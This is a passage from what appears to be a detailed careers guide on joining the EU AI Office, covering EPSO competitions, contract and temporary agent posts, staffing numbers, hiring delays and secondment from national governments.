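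These averages are a poor guide for a candidate who prepares. Applying takes little more than filling in a form, so many applicants never take the exam or take it without practising. Suppose that 30% miss the exam, as in the January trial, and that 40% of the rest fail the reasoning tests. About 73,000 people would then be competing for the 1,490 places, a success rate of 2%. The 40% is an assumption, since EPSO has not released the pass rate. The real figure could easily be higher or lower, but that would not change the point.

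The exam is hard even for people who prepare. About 10% of the applicants already work for the EU institutions. That is more than 17,000 people, or nearly twelve for every place, and many of them know the subject matter, have taken EPSO tests before and badly want a permanent contract. If 25,000 people in total prepare seriously and take all the places, their average chance is 6%. A fast reader who practises for months can expect better odds, but would still be unwise to turn down another job while waiting.

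The insiders' guess that people on the list have a one in three chance of recruitment may also be misleading for AI specialists. A department has little reason to prefer one politics graduate to another, but A.3 has struggled to find people with the skills of an experienced model evaluator. Such a person probably has a much better chance than one in three once on the list, and the main difficulty is getting onto it.

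### Whether the exam selects for AI expertise

EPSO designs the graduate competition to find generalists rather than experts. It looks for people who can apply the methods of policymaking in any department, and an official may well work in several over a career. Batista Cabanas and Heinz also point out that tests of general mental ability, such as verbal and numerical reasoning, are strong predictors of job performance. A standard exam is also practical, because EPSO has to compare tens of thousands of people in 24 languages, under conditions that all the institutions have agreed on, and disappointed candidates can challenge the outcome in court.

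Salles defends the digital skills test on similar grounds. He told Euronews that digital literacy has become essential for officials, that the institutions decided together to include the test, and that it is "not a technical coding exam". Candidates who have trained a language model may find some questions trivial, but so may thousands of others who have used office software for years.

Some candidates interviewed for the article thought the exam was too general and ignored people's backgrounds. People outside the institutions make a more serious complaint, that officials without specialist knowledge will write bad rules for complicated industries. The AI Act is a good example of this danger because it leaves so many technical decisions to the staff who apply it.

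The exam does almost nothing to identify AI specialists. It has no questions about machine learning, and the two reasoning tests in which technical people might have an edge do not count towards the ranking. An interpretability researcher gets no credit for years of research and can rank below a history graduate who reads faster and knows how the EU adopts its budget. This is a poor way to choose someone to judge whether a company has tested its model properly, though it is reasonable for jobs that involve coordinating files between departments.

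AI governance specialists are in a better position because they tend to read and write a lot, and many already know how the EU makes law. The exam tests part of what they do, but it cannot distinguish someone who has worked on the AI Act for three years from someone who learned the main facts from a revision guide.

### The specialist competition in AI

EPSO also runs competitions for specialists, such as auditors and IT experts, and continued to do so during the years without a generalist competition. On 8 September 2026, it opened EPSO/AD/430/26, a competition at grade AD8 with 240 places in artificial intelligence and 254 in cybersecurity (EPSO, 2026). Candidates could apply in only one field, and the deadline was 13 October.

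The experience that a candidate for the AI field needed depended on the degree:

- seven years with a three-year degree in a relevant subject
- six years with a four-year degree in a relevant subject
- five years with a five-year degree in a relevant subject
- nine years with a degree in any other subject

EPSO's list of relevant subjects is broad and includes computer science, mathematics, statistics, data science and electrical engineering. Other disciplines count if the candidate specialised in AI, took at least a semester's worth of courses on it or wrote a university thesis about it. A master's degree or doctorate in a relevant subject can also make up for an unrelated first degree, so a philosophy graduate with a master's in machine learning is not at a disadvantage.

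The experience must be paid and come after the qualifying degree. A doctorate counts for up to three years, even if unpaid. Someone with five years of study in computer science, a doctorate on AI and two years at a research institute would just qualify, but a researcher with a master's degree and three years at an AI company would not.

EPSO also adjusts for jobs that were only partly about AI. If more than 75% of the work was relevant, the whole period counts. If 50–75% was relevant, three quarters of the period counts, and if 25–50% was relevant, half counts. Periods with less than 25% relevant work don't count. A ministry official who spent 60% of her time on AI policy for six years would get credit for four and a half years. Applicants from policy jobs therefore benefit from an employer's letter that describes their AI work in detail.

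The selection also works differently from the graduate competition. Candidates take the same three reasoning tests but only have to pass them. They then answer 30 multiple-choice questions on AI in 40 minutes, and their score on that test alone determines their ranking. EPSO marks essays and checks documents only for about the top 360 candidates in the AI field, and the essay is also pass or fail. Candidates have until 14 January 2027 to upload their diplomas and proof of experience. EPSO's *Apply for the ICT competition (AD8)* repeats this deadline in English.

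Thirty quick questions are a crude measure of expertise. They can show whether someone knows the field, but not whether that person can design an evaluation that a model won't recognise as a test, or notice what a company has left out of a safety report. The experience requirement probably does more to ensure quality. Working AI researchers still have an advantage on the questions over candidates who have only memorised facts about the EU.

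EPSO does not appear to have published the number of applicants, but it is almost certainly far smaller than for the graduate competition, because most recent graduates lack the required experience. With 5,000 applicants in the AI field, the average chance of success would be nearly 5%. It would take about 28,000 to bring it down to the graduate competition's 0.85%.

Not all 240 places will lead to work on AI safety. EPSO divides the typical duties into three groups. The first is building and running AI systems for the institutions, from choosing software to maintaining data pipelines. The second, governance and compliance, includes designing benchmarks to assess what models can do and what risks they pose. The third is policy and enforcement, where specialists follow the market for general-purpose models, look out for new risks and make sure enforcement decisions are technically sound.

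A safety specialist will want a job from the second or third group, and the AI Office is the obvious place to look. But every EU institution and agency can recruit from the list, and many of them need people to install chatbots. As with the graduate list, successful candidates will have to approach the right units themselves.

### AI law and other coming competitions

Lawyers may soon have a similar opportunity. EPSO's *Upcoming opportunities* (2026), last updated on 8 September, lists a competition for lawyers at grade AD7, EPSO/AD/433/26, with artificial intelligence law as one of its four fields. EPSO plans to open it on 9 December 2026 and close it on 20 January 2027, but has not confirmed either date. EPSO will give the number of places, the required experience and the tests in the notice of competition.

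These plans change often. In June, EU Training's *EPSO Competitions 2026* (2026) reported that EPSO had moved the AI law competition, along with several others, to 2027. By September, EPSO had brought the law competition forward. A lawyer who relied on the summer calendar could easily miss the application period, which lasts six weeks and includes Christmas.

Technical specialists who missed the October deadline may have to wait longer. EPSO's provisional list for 2027 has only one information technology competition, planned for November, and it is for assistants, not administrators. The competition for data management experts that EPSO planned for October 2026 was also at assistant level. Someone who wants to evaluate models at the AI Office in 2027 will therefore probably have to start on a temporary contract.

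### From a contract to a permanent post

People on such contracts often hope to become officials through an internal competition. Article 29 of the Staff Regulations sets the order in which an institution fills a vacant post. The institution first considers transferring or promoting its own officials. It then considers officials who want to move from other institutions, and it can also hold an internal competition. Open competitions come after that, although under the same article the vast majority of officials should enter through them.

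Internal competitions are normally for officials and temporary agents. An institution can admit contract agents only in exceptional cases, and only after they have completed the three years' service the CEOS requires. Those in function group IV can compete for administrator posts only at AD5 or AD6. Contract agents appointed through internal competitions can make up at most 5% of all appointments made each year at the grades open to them.

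The Commission held two large internal competitions for administrators in 2026. One of these, COM/AD5/108/2026, has 100 places at AD5. It tests reasoning and knowledge of the EU, followed by a written and an oral test, according to EU Training's *2026 COM Internal Competition AD5 Administrators Webcast*. In the oral test, candidates can show what they have learned on the job, which the open competition never lets them do. However, it is a general exam, and the 100 places are for the whole Commission, not just the AI Office.

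The other competition, COM/AD/107/2026, also has 100 places, but at AD7. Eligible temporary agents can take part (Revy, *2026 COM Internal Competition AD7*), but contract agents cannot, because the law does not let them compete above AD6. Two people who do similar work in the same unit can therefore have very different prospects, and a specialist who can choose between the two contracts is better off with the temporary agent post.

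Contract agents also have a limited period in which to pass an internal competition. A technology specialist who joins the AI Office in early 2027 can first enter one in early 2030, provided the Office has renewed the initial one-year contract. The six-year limit on Commission contracts then leaves three years to pass. If the Commission held a suitable competition every two years, the specialist would get one or two attempts. Open competitions can be entered at any time, so it is better not to wait for an internal one.

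Passing a competition does not turn a contract agent's job into a permanent one. The agent's unit can keep them as an official only if it has an official post to fill. If it has none, the agent may have to move to another department, in which case the AI Office would lose a trained evaluator.

Article 29(2) lets an institution use a procedure other than a competition to recruit its most senior officials and, "in exceptional cases", to fill posts that require special qualifications. The Commission could try to justify using the exception for a few people who can test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The AI Office does not appear to have used it for its specialists. A rejected candidate could challenge in court the claim that the case was exceptional. The Commission's argument will also become weaker once EPSO has a list of up to 240 AI specialists, unless the Commission can show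 that none of them has the skills it needs.

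## Contract and temporary posts in the AI Office

The AI Office has hired technical specialists from outside mainly as contract agents. Candidates have to pass an EPSO test, but the Office decides whom to invite, and it looks for people who know about AI. This is the most direct route for someone who wants to examine frontier models for the EU. But the first contract lasts only a year, and nobody can stay longer than six years without passing a competition. The Office also has some temporary agent posts. These last longer, but people already in the EU civil service get priority for most of them.

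### The July 2026 call

In July 2026 the European Commission invited expressions of interest in about 40 contract agent jobs enforcing the AI Act at the AI Office. The Office expects to fill them during 2027, if it gets the money. When the call came out, the EU had not yet agreed its budget for 2027 or its long-term budget for 2028–2034, and the Commission reserved the right to change, postpone or stop the recruitment. The long-term budget matters even for jobs that start in 2027, because a one-year contract that begins in June 2027 would come up for renewal in June 2028.

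Applicants had to choose one of four profiles. Three are in function group IV and one is in function group III, the level below.

| Profile | Function group | Education and experience the call asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Technology specialist | IV | A match with at least one of ten sub-profiles, or a similar mix of skills |
| Legal officer | IV | A master's degree in law and two years' relevant experience, or a bachelor's and three years |
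| Operations specialist | IV | Experience in coordination, project management or office processes |
| Paralegal | III | A relevant post-secondary diploma and two years' relevant experience |

The ten technology sub-profiles run from machine learning engineering to forecasting. Three of them suit safety researchers:

- AI safety specialists work on model evaluations, red-teaming, interpretability, alignment, jailbreaking and safety monitoring.
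- AI risk-area specialists combine a knowledge of AI with expertise in a particular danger, such as loss of control, biological weapons or harmful manipulation.
- AI security specialists protect model weights, audit systems or assess how much a model could help an attacker.

Many researchers will fit more than one of these, which the call allows. The Commission has not said how it will divide the 40 jobs among the profiles. If half go to technology specialists, about 20 people would cover all ten sub-profiles, and only a few of them may come from safety research in the narrow sense.

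The Office's first call, in March 2024, was stricter about qualifications. It required a master's degree in computing, engineering or another relevant field and at least a year of technical work, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Experience with evaluations, alignment and red-teaming was an advantage but not a requirement. The 2026 call lists these skills as a separate specialism and doesn't specify a degree subject for technologists. Applicants still need a degree, because the CEOS normally requires at least three years of university study for function group IV.

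The AI Office has shifted its emphasis in hiring lawyers from drafting to investigation. The European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) asked legal officers for practical experience of drafting and reviewing guidelines, decisions and other legal documents. By 2026 the Office wanted people who had carried out audits, compliance assessments or investigations under EU digital, competition or product safety law. Lawyers qualify whether they did this work for a company or a regulator.

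AI governance specialists without a law degree have a harder choice. The 2024 announcement included a policy officer profile for people with three years' experience in EU digital policy, but the 2026 call has no equivalent. Some could apply as technology specialists, because the sub-profiles include auditors, analysts who forecast AI's development, and social scientists who study its effects. Others would have to apply for operations jobs, which involve tracking companies' submissions and preparing briefings. They would work close to the enforcement cases but have less say in the outcomes.

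The Office also advertises contract jobs one at a time. For example, the European Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026) advertised a post in unit A.2 in the same month as the large call. Anyone who missed the September deadline can watch the EU Careers website for similar notices.

### From the application form to an offer

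Candidates for the 40 jobs had to register twice. One registration is in the Contract Agents Selection Tool (CAST), EPSO's database of people who want contract jobs, which is open all year. Candidates enter their education and work experience and apply for at least one profile in the right function group. EPSO tests them only after a department that might hire them puts them forward, and they cannot ask to take the test themselves.

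The other registration was the AI Office's own form, which candidates used to express interest in the Office's jobs in particular. It closed at midday on 8 September 2026. DG CONNECT selects only people who are also in the EPSO database, so even an excellent evaluator who filled in the form cannot be selected without also registering for CAST.

The Office keeps the forms, searches them whenever a job becomes available, and contacts the people whose profiles are the "best matches". It does not explain in the call how it ranks them or give a date by which applicants will hear. Most applicants probably fail at this stage, and many may never find out. Since someone will search the forms with a particular vacancy in mind, a specific description such as "Built cyber evaluations for language models" should work better than a general one such as "experience in AI safety".

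People who match may then have to take the CAST test, a computer-based multiple-choice exam with verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning questions like those in the graduate competition. Candidates only need to pass, rather than compete with 174,000 others for a place in a ranking. But a good researcher who has never practised such questions under time pressure can fail, and lose the job for reasons unrelated to AI. It makes sense to practise soon after registering, before any invitation arrives.

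An interview tests the skills the particular job requires, and the Office may hold it before or after the exam. The interview is a good time to find out which unit the job is in, because the call covers both A.2 and A.3. The Commission may also give a successful candidate a job title and description that differ from those in the call, so someone who applied to test models could end up mostly supporting investigations.

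According to the call, passing both the test and the interview does not guarantee an offer. The Office may not get the budget for the post, or it may prefer someone else. Conflict-of-interest rules can also cause problems at this stage, particularly for people who hold shares in an AI company. Candidates are safer keeping their current job until the contract arrives.

Since the deadline, the Commission does not appear to have announced how many people applied or when it will hold interviews. The jobs are spread over 2027, so a successful applicant might start in January, four months after the deadline, or not until December.

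### The six-year limit

The CEOS calls people on these contracts "contract staff for auxiliary tasks", which understates work that may include finding out whether a model can help build a biological weapon. It also requires contract agents in function group IV to work under the supervision of officials or temporary agents. In practice, someone else will sign the important documents, even when the contract agent knows far more about the models than the supervisor does.

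Nine months of the first year are probation, and the Commission does not have to extend the contract afterwards. Someone who moves to Brussels with a family may therefore spend most of that year not knowing whether the job will continue.

The limit will also cause problems for the Office. Technology specialists who arrived in 2024 and 2025 will reach it in 2030 and 2031, and will have to leave unless they have passed a competition and an official post is available. By then they will have followed the same companies through several generations of models, and their replacements will not know the early cases as well. Such limits exist partly to stop employers from using temporary staff for permanent work. Supervising AI companies is permanent work, so the Office would benefit more from additional official posts than from a longer limit.

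Contract agents can have more job security elsewhere, since EU agencies, the Commission's representations and delegations, and certain administrative offices can offer them indefinite contracts. Despite its name, the AI Office is not one of those offices, because it is part of an ordinary department. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, can offer indefinite contracts, so it may interest people who work on AI-enabled attacks.

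### How temporary agent posts differ

In December that year, the European Commission (2025) advertised a temporary agent post in unit A.2 for a team leader in charge of the AI Office's communication strategy. The job had little to do with safety testing, but the notice shows how the procedure works. Applicants emailed a CV and an application form to the unit, and did not need to register in CAST or take an EPSO test. A panel used these documents to decide whom to interview, and the interviews were mainly in English.

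Applying for a temporary post is simpler than applying for a contract post, but officials and people on reserve lists have priority over outsiders. The Commission first announces the job to them and can hire a temporary agent only if none of them is the best fit. An outsider may therefore spend days applying for a post that an official is likely to get.

The notice cites Article 2(b) and 2(d) of the CEOS. Both provisions let an institution fill a permanent post with a temporary agent for a limited time, and 2(d) applies when the research budget funds the post. Article 2(a) covers posts that the budget classes as temporary. The Commission can advertise those on EPSO's website without offering them internally first. Outsiders have a better chance of getting a job if the notice cites 2(a).

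The AI Office offers low grades for the experience it wants. For the communication post, it asked for at least five years of professional experience in several areas, including speaking on behalf of a public institution, and at least four years leading or coordinating a team. It offered AD5 to AD7, depending on qualifications and experience, with higher grades only in exceptional cases. A new graduate who passes the general competition also starts at AD5.

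An earlier notice, published in the spring (European Commission, 2025), advertised a legal team leader's job at AD5 to AD12, but the normal grade for a temporary agent was AD5. The Commission could offer AD6 or AD7 for reasons that included labour market conditions, which would have given an AI specialist a good argument for a higher grade. It could offer AD8, the maximum for a temporary agent, only in "very exceptional circumstances". The grades above AD8 were presumably for serving officials, who can keep their grade when they move.

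Contract lengths changed between the two notices because the Commission had adopted new rules on temporary agents. The spring notice offered one to three years with a single extension of up to two, for a maximum of five years. The December notice offered up to four years with a single extension of up to two. Temporary agents can now stay for up to six years, the same as contract agents, but their first contract can cover four of those years, which makes it easier to rent a flat or move a family. Temporary agents have a nine-month probation period.

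Both notices were for team leaders in A.2. The Office has recruited its evaluators through the calls for contract agents, so most safety researchers will not get to choose between the two contracts. For those who do, the temporary agent post is usually the better choice, even at a disappointing grade.

### Who the Office has hired since 2024

The Commission started recruiting before the AI Office began work in June 2024. In March 2024 it invited applications from technology specialists and administrative assistants, with a deadline of 27 March for the specialists and interviews from late spring to autumn. It held another round for technology specialists in July. The two rounds brought in 27 technology specialists, according to Transformer.

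The calls for legal and policy officers followed on 12 December 2024, with a deadline of 15 January 2025. The Commission planned to interview candidates early in 2025 and have the first recruits start from spring. Recruits could join any of the Office's then five units, so a policy officer might have worked on promoting AI in hospitals or farming.

Besides Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who came from Oxford and UK AISI, Transformer names Simon Möller, who joined the AI Safety unit from Google. All three left employers that compete with the Office for staff, so the Office can evidently attract such people despite what it pays. Three people are too few to show much about the typical recruit, however. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Parliament in 2026 that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". That is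 encouraging for applicants from security who have never published on alignment.

### Two senior jobs that stayed empty

The AI Safety unit had no permanent head for its first year and a half. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (17 June 2024) reported that the Commission had filled all the senior posts except head of that unit and lead scientific adviser, and did not expect to announce either appointment before the summer.

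Matthieu Delescluse became head of the unit in December 2025, as Bertuzzi reported. The post had been vacant until then, although Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024), citing the news service Contexte, had reported that it would go to Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs who had steered the AI Act through Parliament.

The scientific adviser took even longer to find. The adviser leads the Office's scientific approach to general-purpose models, especially how it tests them. MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported that the Commission at first looked only among its existing staff. Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that this was a mistake. They thought it highly unlikely that a leading AI scientist was already working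 in the EU institutions. They also expected the choice of adviser to affect hiring, since good researchers want to work for someone whose judgement they respect. Britain and the United States had recruited well-known researchers for their institutes within months.

The Commission searched internally for a lead scientific adviser to the AI Office, found no one suitable, and opened the post to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*. It advertised the job in November and December 2024 and received "dozens of applications", but in May 2025 a senior official said it was still recruiting, according to Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. The Commission said it would prefer a candidate from a European country. The post was still empty in December 2025.

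The post of Lead Scientific Advisor eventually went to Alessandro Abate, a professor of verification and control at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* gives no date for the appointment but places it when the EU was beginning to enforce key parts of the AI Act, which suggests the summer of 2026, about two years after the Office opened. Abate studies how to verify and control systems whose behaviour is partly random, including autonomous systems and AI. The European Commission also lists him among the 60 members of its scientific panel, where his nationality is given as Italian, so he is an EU citizen although the Office recruited him from a British university.

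The Office still recruited good people despite the delay, which Petropoulos and Reddel had feared might prevent it. But because of the delay, the first evaluators had to start work without the person who was supposed to set the scientific direction. New recruits in 2027 will have both a head of unit and a scientific adviser, an improvement on what Brauner and the others had when they arrived.

### How many people work there

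Reports from 2026 give very different numbers for the AI Office's staff, mostly because they count different things. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen told Parliament before the enforcement powers began that the Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in the AI Safety unit. At the end of July, Stan (2026) gave a figure of 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, but this covers only the unit that evaluates models. In September, the New York Times put the AI Safety unit at about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

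The small remaining gap between 36 and "more than 40" may exist because a few people left, or because only one count includes trainees and experts on loan from national governments. Either way, the unit has around 40 people. Unit A.2 has roughly another 30, and the rest of the Office mostly works on other things.

An Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), said the Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. These are most likely the "approximately 40" contract jobs in the July call. If so, none of the 38 was in place when enforcement began on 2 August, and they will arrive during 2027 if the budget allows. They would bring the combined staff of A.2 and A.3 to about 110. An earlier MLex report, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*,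 put the number of extra staff at 53, but that included people to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision.

The table lists the 2026 figures alongside earlier ones. The May 2024 figure is a planned number, which the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported when the Commission announced the Office. The December 2024 figure comes from Axel Voss, a German centre-right member of the European Parliament, who counted only about 30 people working specifically on the AI Act.

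| Date | Whole AI Office | AI Safety unit |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (plan for June) | More than 140 | Not given |
| December 2024 | About 85 | Not given |
| May 2025 | 100 | Not given |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Not given |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | More than 40 |
| July 2026 | Not given | 36 |
| September 2026 | Not given | About 40 |

Voss wanted the Office to have more than 200 people implementing the Act by the end of 2025, and pointed out that Britain's institute already had over 150 even though it had no law to enforce. The Office still has far fewer than 200. In autumn 2026, after that summer's hacking incidents, Voss complained again that enforcement was "not on the level" it should be.

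Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have since asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech technology site. The article does not name the signatories or explain how they arrived at 160. It compares the figure with the 36 staff in place when enforcement began. That comparison makes sense only if the letter is about the people who supervise models, because the Office as a whole already has more than 140 staff.

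To grow from 36 people to 160 by the end of 2030, the unit would need to add almost 30 a year, about 50% more than the roughly 20 a year it added in its first two years. From 2030, the Office would also have to replace contract agents who reach the six-year limit. This seems achievable if there is enough money, but the calls would have to be larger and more frequent than they have been.

A separate open letter in November 2026 gave a better reason for hiring more technical staff. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, wrote to EU leaders together with two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the letter as arguing that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those declarations,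 such as how much computing power a company has used or how a model performed in an evaluation. Lawyers and project managers cannot do that without people who can rerun the tests.

### Whether slow hiring loses good candidates

Risto Uuk, who writes the newsletter and works for the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some potential recruits took other jobs while waiting for the Office to process their applications. Hiring took several months, according to the article. The article gives no figure for how many candidates the Office lost. Uuk's employer wants stricter enforcement and funds Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.

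The Commission's own dates support the complaint, though. In December 2024 it wrote that the March 2024 calls were "currently undergoing recruitment", so some candidates from the first round had been waiting for nearly nine months. The legal and policy calls were meant to be faster, with a few months between the deadline and the first day of work. In the 2026 call, the planned wait is four to fifteen months.

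The Office has also repeatedly missed its own staffing targets. It was supposed to open with more than 140 staff in June 2024 but reached that number about two years later. In May 2025 it had 100 people and planned to have 140 by the end of the year. By the autumn it had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by December, which would have brought it to 160, but the following year Virkkunen still put the figure at only "more than 140". Slow procedures probably explain part of the shortfall, and departures and tight budgets may also have contributed.

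Part of the wait comes from the way the Commission recruits. A call creates a pool of candidates, and the AI Office draws on it when it has a vacancy and the money to fill it. This saves the Office from advertising every job separately. Despite the wait, the Commission built a safety unit of about 40 mostly technical people from nothing in two years, under rules it cannot change by itself. Candidates who want to be regulators may also be more patient than those choosing between two AI companies.

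Even so, the pool works badly for the people the Office most needs. An experienced evaluator who applied in September 2026 may not get a call until the following summer, after accepting a job elsewhere. Those still available by then will tend to be people with fewer offers. The Office could reduce the problem with little effort by telling applicants within a few weeks whether they are likely to match a job, and by letting the strongest take the CAST test straight away.

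Until it does, applicants should keep looking for other jobs. Anyone who gets another offer should write to the Office's recruitment address and say so. The Office may not be able to move faster, but it can only try to keep a candidate if it knows about the other offer.

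## Secondment from national governments and outside expert roles

A civil servant in a member state can work at the AI Office without taking an EPSO test if their employer agrees to lend them to the Commission as a seconded national expert. The employer keeps paying their salary, and they have a job to return to, but they have no right to stay at the Commission afterwards. Specialists outside government can contribute without joining the staff, by sitting on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office or by working for one of its contractors.

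### How the Commission appoints an expert

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* (2008) sets the rules for secondment. The Commission has since amended the decision, but *SNE recruitment* (2026), a vacancy notice from February, still cites it as the governing text.

The Commission's human resources department sends vacancy notices to the member states' permanent representations, which are in effect their embassies to the EU. In July 2026, for example, Charalambous (2026), a head of unit in that department, asked the representations to pass a batch of notices to the relevant ministries. Candidates get two months to apply, or one month under a shortened deadline. They send a CV through the channel their administration has set up, and the permanent representation forwards it to the Commission, which ignores applications that come straight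 from a candidate or an employer. Since a ministry needs time to approve and forward an application, the real deadline may well be earlier than the one in the notice.

Once the department with the vacancy has chosen someone, the Commission and the permanent representation set the terms in an exchange of letters. The initial secondment lasts between six months and two years. An expert who has served the normal maximum of four years must usually wait six years before another secondment.

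The employer also keeps paying for the expert's pension and social security. When the decision took effect in 2009, the Commission's usual allowance for living costs in Brussels was €119.39 a day, including weekends, plus up to €673.67 a month depending on distance from home. An expert from Warsaw would have received about €3,940 in a 30-day month on top of a Polish salary. The amounts rise with officials' pay, so they are higher now. To qualify, experts must meet the same conditions as officials claiming the expatriation allowance. These conditions generally exclude people who have already lived in Belgium for several years.

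Some secondments are "cost-free" for the Commission, which pays only for work expenses such as official trips. Anyone considering one may want to ask their employer who will pay their rent in Brussels.

### Eligible employers and nationalities

Experts need three years' experience at a level equivalent to an administrator's and at least twelve months with their current employer, and the type of employer matters a great deal.

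| Employer | Can it second someone to the Commission? |
|---|---|
| Ministry, court, central bank, parliamentary service or local authority | Yes |
| Public intergovernmental organisation | Yes |
| Public agency or regulator | With case-by-case approval from the Commission's head of human resources |
| Independent university or nonprofit research institute | With the same approval |
| Campaigning NGO or private company | Only if the commissioner responsible for staff makes an exception |

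A think tank that mainly does research might count as a research institute, but an organisation that mainly campaigns probably would not. The restriction exists to protect the Commission from private interests, so an exception for an AI company's employee seems very unlikely.

The decision's nationality rules are slightly broader than those for staff. They admit citizens of the EU, of the four EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), and of countries that are negotiating to join the EU and have a staff agreement with the Commission. Individual notices can be narrower, and both AI Office notices described below were open only to member states.

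Britons fall outside all these groups. The head of human resources can waive the nationality condition, so a British citizen who works for a German ministry could in theory be seconded. A civil servant in London would also need someone to forward the application. The decision lets a non-member country's diplomatic mission do this, but only for vacancies open to that country's nationals. Even an Irish citizen at UK AISI, who meets the nationality condition, would have no one to forward the application unless the Commission agreed to a special arrangement. The Commission could open a post to Britain, since its vacancy form has had a space for naming non-member countries.

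### Limits on the work, and divided loyalties

Seconded experts assist officials and temporary agents. They may not do a manager's job, even as a stand-in. If they attend an outside meeting alone, they can only observe, unless the head of their department gives them written instructions. They can never negotiate or make commitments for the Commission by themselves. Only the Commission approves the results of their work and signs the documents.

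Within those limits, seconded experts can do substantial work. The duties listed in the European Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2024), for the digital policy post in unit A.2, included investigating possible infringements of the AI Act, requesting documents from companies and helping with joint investigations by the Commission and member states.

Like officials, experts must act only in the EU's interest and may not take instructions from any government, including their own. But their government pays them and will decide what job they get when they return. An expert on loan from the French economy ministry would be in an awkward position if the AI Office opened a case against Mistral, the French developer. As a safeguard, the decision requires the department to describe the planned duties before the secondment starts, and the expert and the employer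 to confirm in writing that they know of no conflict of interest. This should catch the obvious cases, but it can't do much about an expert who is hoping for a promotion at home, so it helps that an official has to approve the expert's work.

The employer can also recall the expert with three months' notice, or immediately if its "essential interests" require it. A ministry with only one or two AI specialists might well recall one in the middle of an investigation. Experts who want to leave early need the consent of both the Commission and their employer.

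### A worked example from Vienna

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) advises EU institutions and governments on rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. FRA's *Seconded National Expert* (2026) is a call for experts on data, AI and digitalisation to join a reserve list for a one-year secondment. FRA extended the deadline to 21 September 2026.

Under its own secondment rules, FRA accepts people from public universities and research organisations on the same terms as ministry staff, but not people from private institutions. Applicants must be nationals of an EU or EFTA country or a country in accession negotiations, so Albanians are eligible but not Britons.

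Candidates need a degree in computer science, AI, data science or a related field, or one in law or social science with a large component of these subjects. Degrees from outside the EU, including British ones, needed a certificate of equivalence by the deadline. FRA also asks for advanced English and, from EU citizens, good knowledge of another EU language.

FRA then scores each application against three essential criteria, and rejects anyone who gets zero on any of them:

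- at least three years' relevant experience
- published work on AI, digitalisation or new technologies in the unit's field
- knowledge of EU digital law, such as the AI Act, the Digital Services Act or data protection rules

The post at the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) suits governance specialists much better than evaluators, because FRA wants someone to run research projects and write reports for non-technical readers. A lawyer who has spent four years at the Dutch justice ministry and wrote a doctoral thesis on algorithmic discrimination, which counts as a publication, should have a good chance of an interview if she has worked on the AI Act. An engineer who has tested models for a national AI institute for five years but never published anything would be ruled out, however good the tests were.

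### Vacancies at the AI Office

Secondments to the AI Office come up only occasionally. The 2024 post in A.2 was for one year. The Commission then published a *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2025) in December for a two-year post in A.4, the unit for innovation and policy coordination, with allowances. The expert would help get more companies and public bodies using AI, prepare meetings of the AI Board (where member states coordinate on the Act) and manage a few funded projects.

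The European Commission (2025) had already advertised the same post that autumn, with a deadline of 25 November. It published the new notice less than three weeks after that deadline. Perhaps too few suitable people had applied, which would be encouraging for anyone whose ministry is willing to second them.

Neither post was in the AI Safety unit. The European Commission (2026) also circulated lists of vacant secondments in February, April, May and July, and none included a job in the AI Office. DG CONNECT mostly sought people to enforce its rules on online platforms. A model evaluator in a national administration could therefore wait years for the right notice. A keen government may be able to speed this up, because the decision allows cost-free secondments under an exchange agreement with the Commission, and a government could propose one.

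### A national job first

Someone who doesn't yet work in government would first have to work there for at least a year before being seconded. A researcher with two years' suitable experience who joins a ministry in January 2027 could start in Brussels in January 2028. A new graduate who joins on the same day would have to wait until January 2030. Both could apply some months earlier, because they only have to meet the conditions by the day the secondment starts.

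Candidates choosing a first employer have to weigh ease of secondment against relevant experience. A digital or economy ministry can second its staff without special approval, but a technical person may do little technical work there. Work at a body such as AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, is closer to the subject and probably better training for the AI Office, but the Commission would have to approve the secondment as an exception. In France, INESIA brings together several public bodies to evaluate AI models, so its specialists' eligibility for secondment would depend on which body employs them. Candidates should therefore ask about past secondments before they accept a national job.

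The national job is also useful in itself, because national officials enforce most of the AI Act and negotiate changes to it. Even for someone who never gets a secondment, it is a better use of the years than waiting on a reserve list.

Governments have reasons to second their staff, who return knowing how the Commission works and whom to call. The Council of the EU adopted rules for seconded experts in its secretariat partly because they can use what they learn there when their country holds the Council presidency. An employer that refuses a long absence may accept a short one. The Commission takes national officials for training stays of three to five months, usually starting in March or October, while their employer continues to pay them. People who have already been seconded experts are not eligible, so the training stay has to come before any secondment.

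A secondment also lets the expert and the unit find out whether they suit each other, and the expert can apply for contract posts while working there.

### The Scientific Panel

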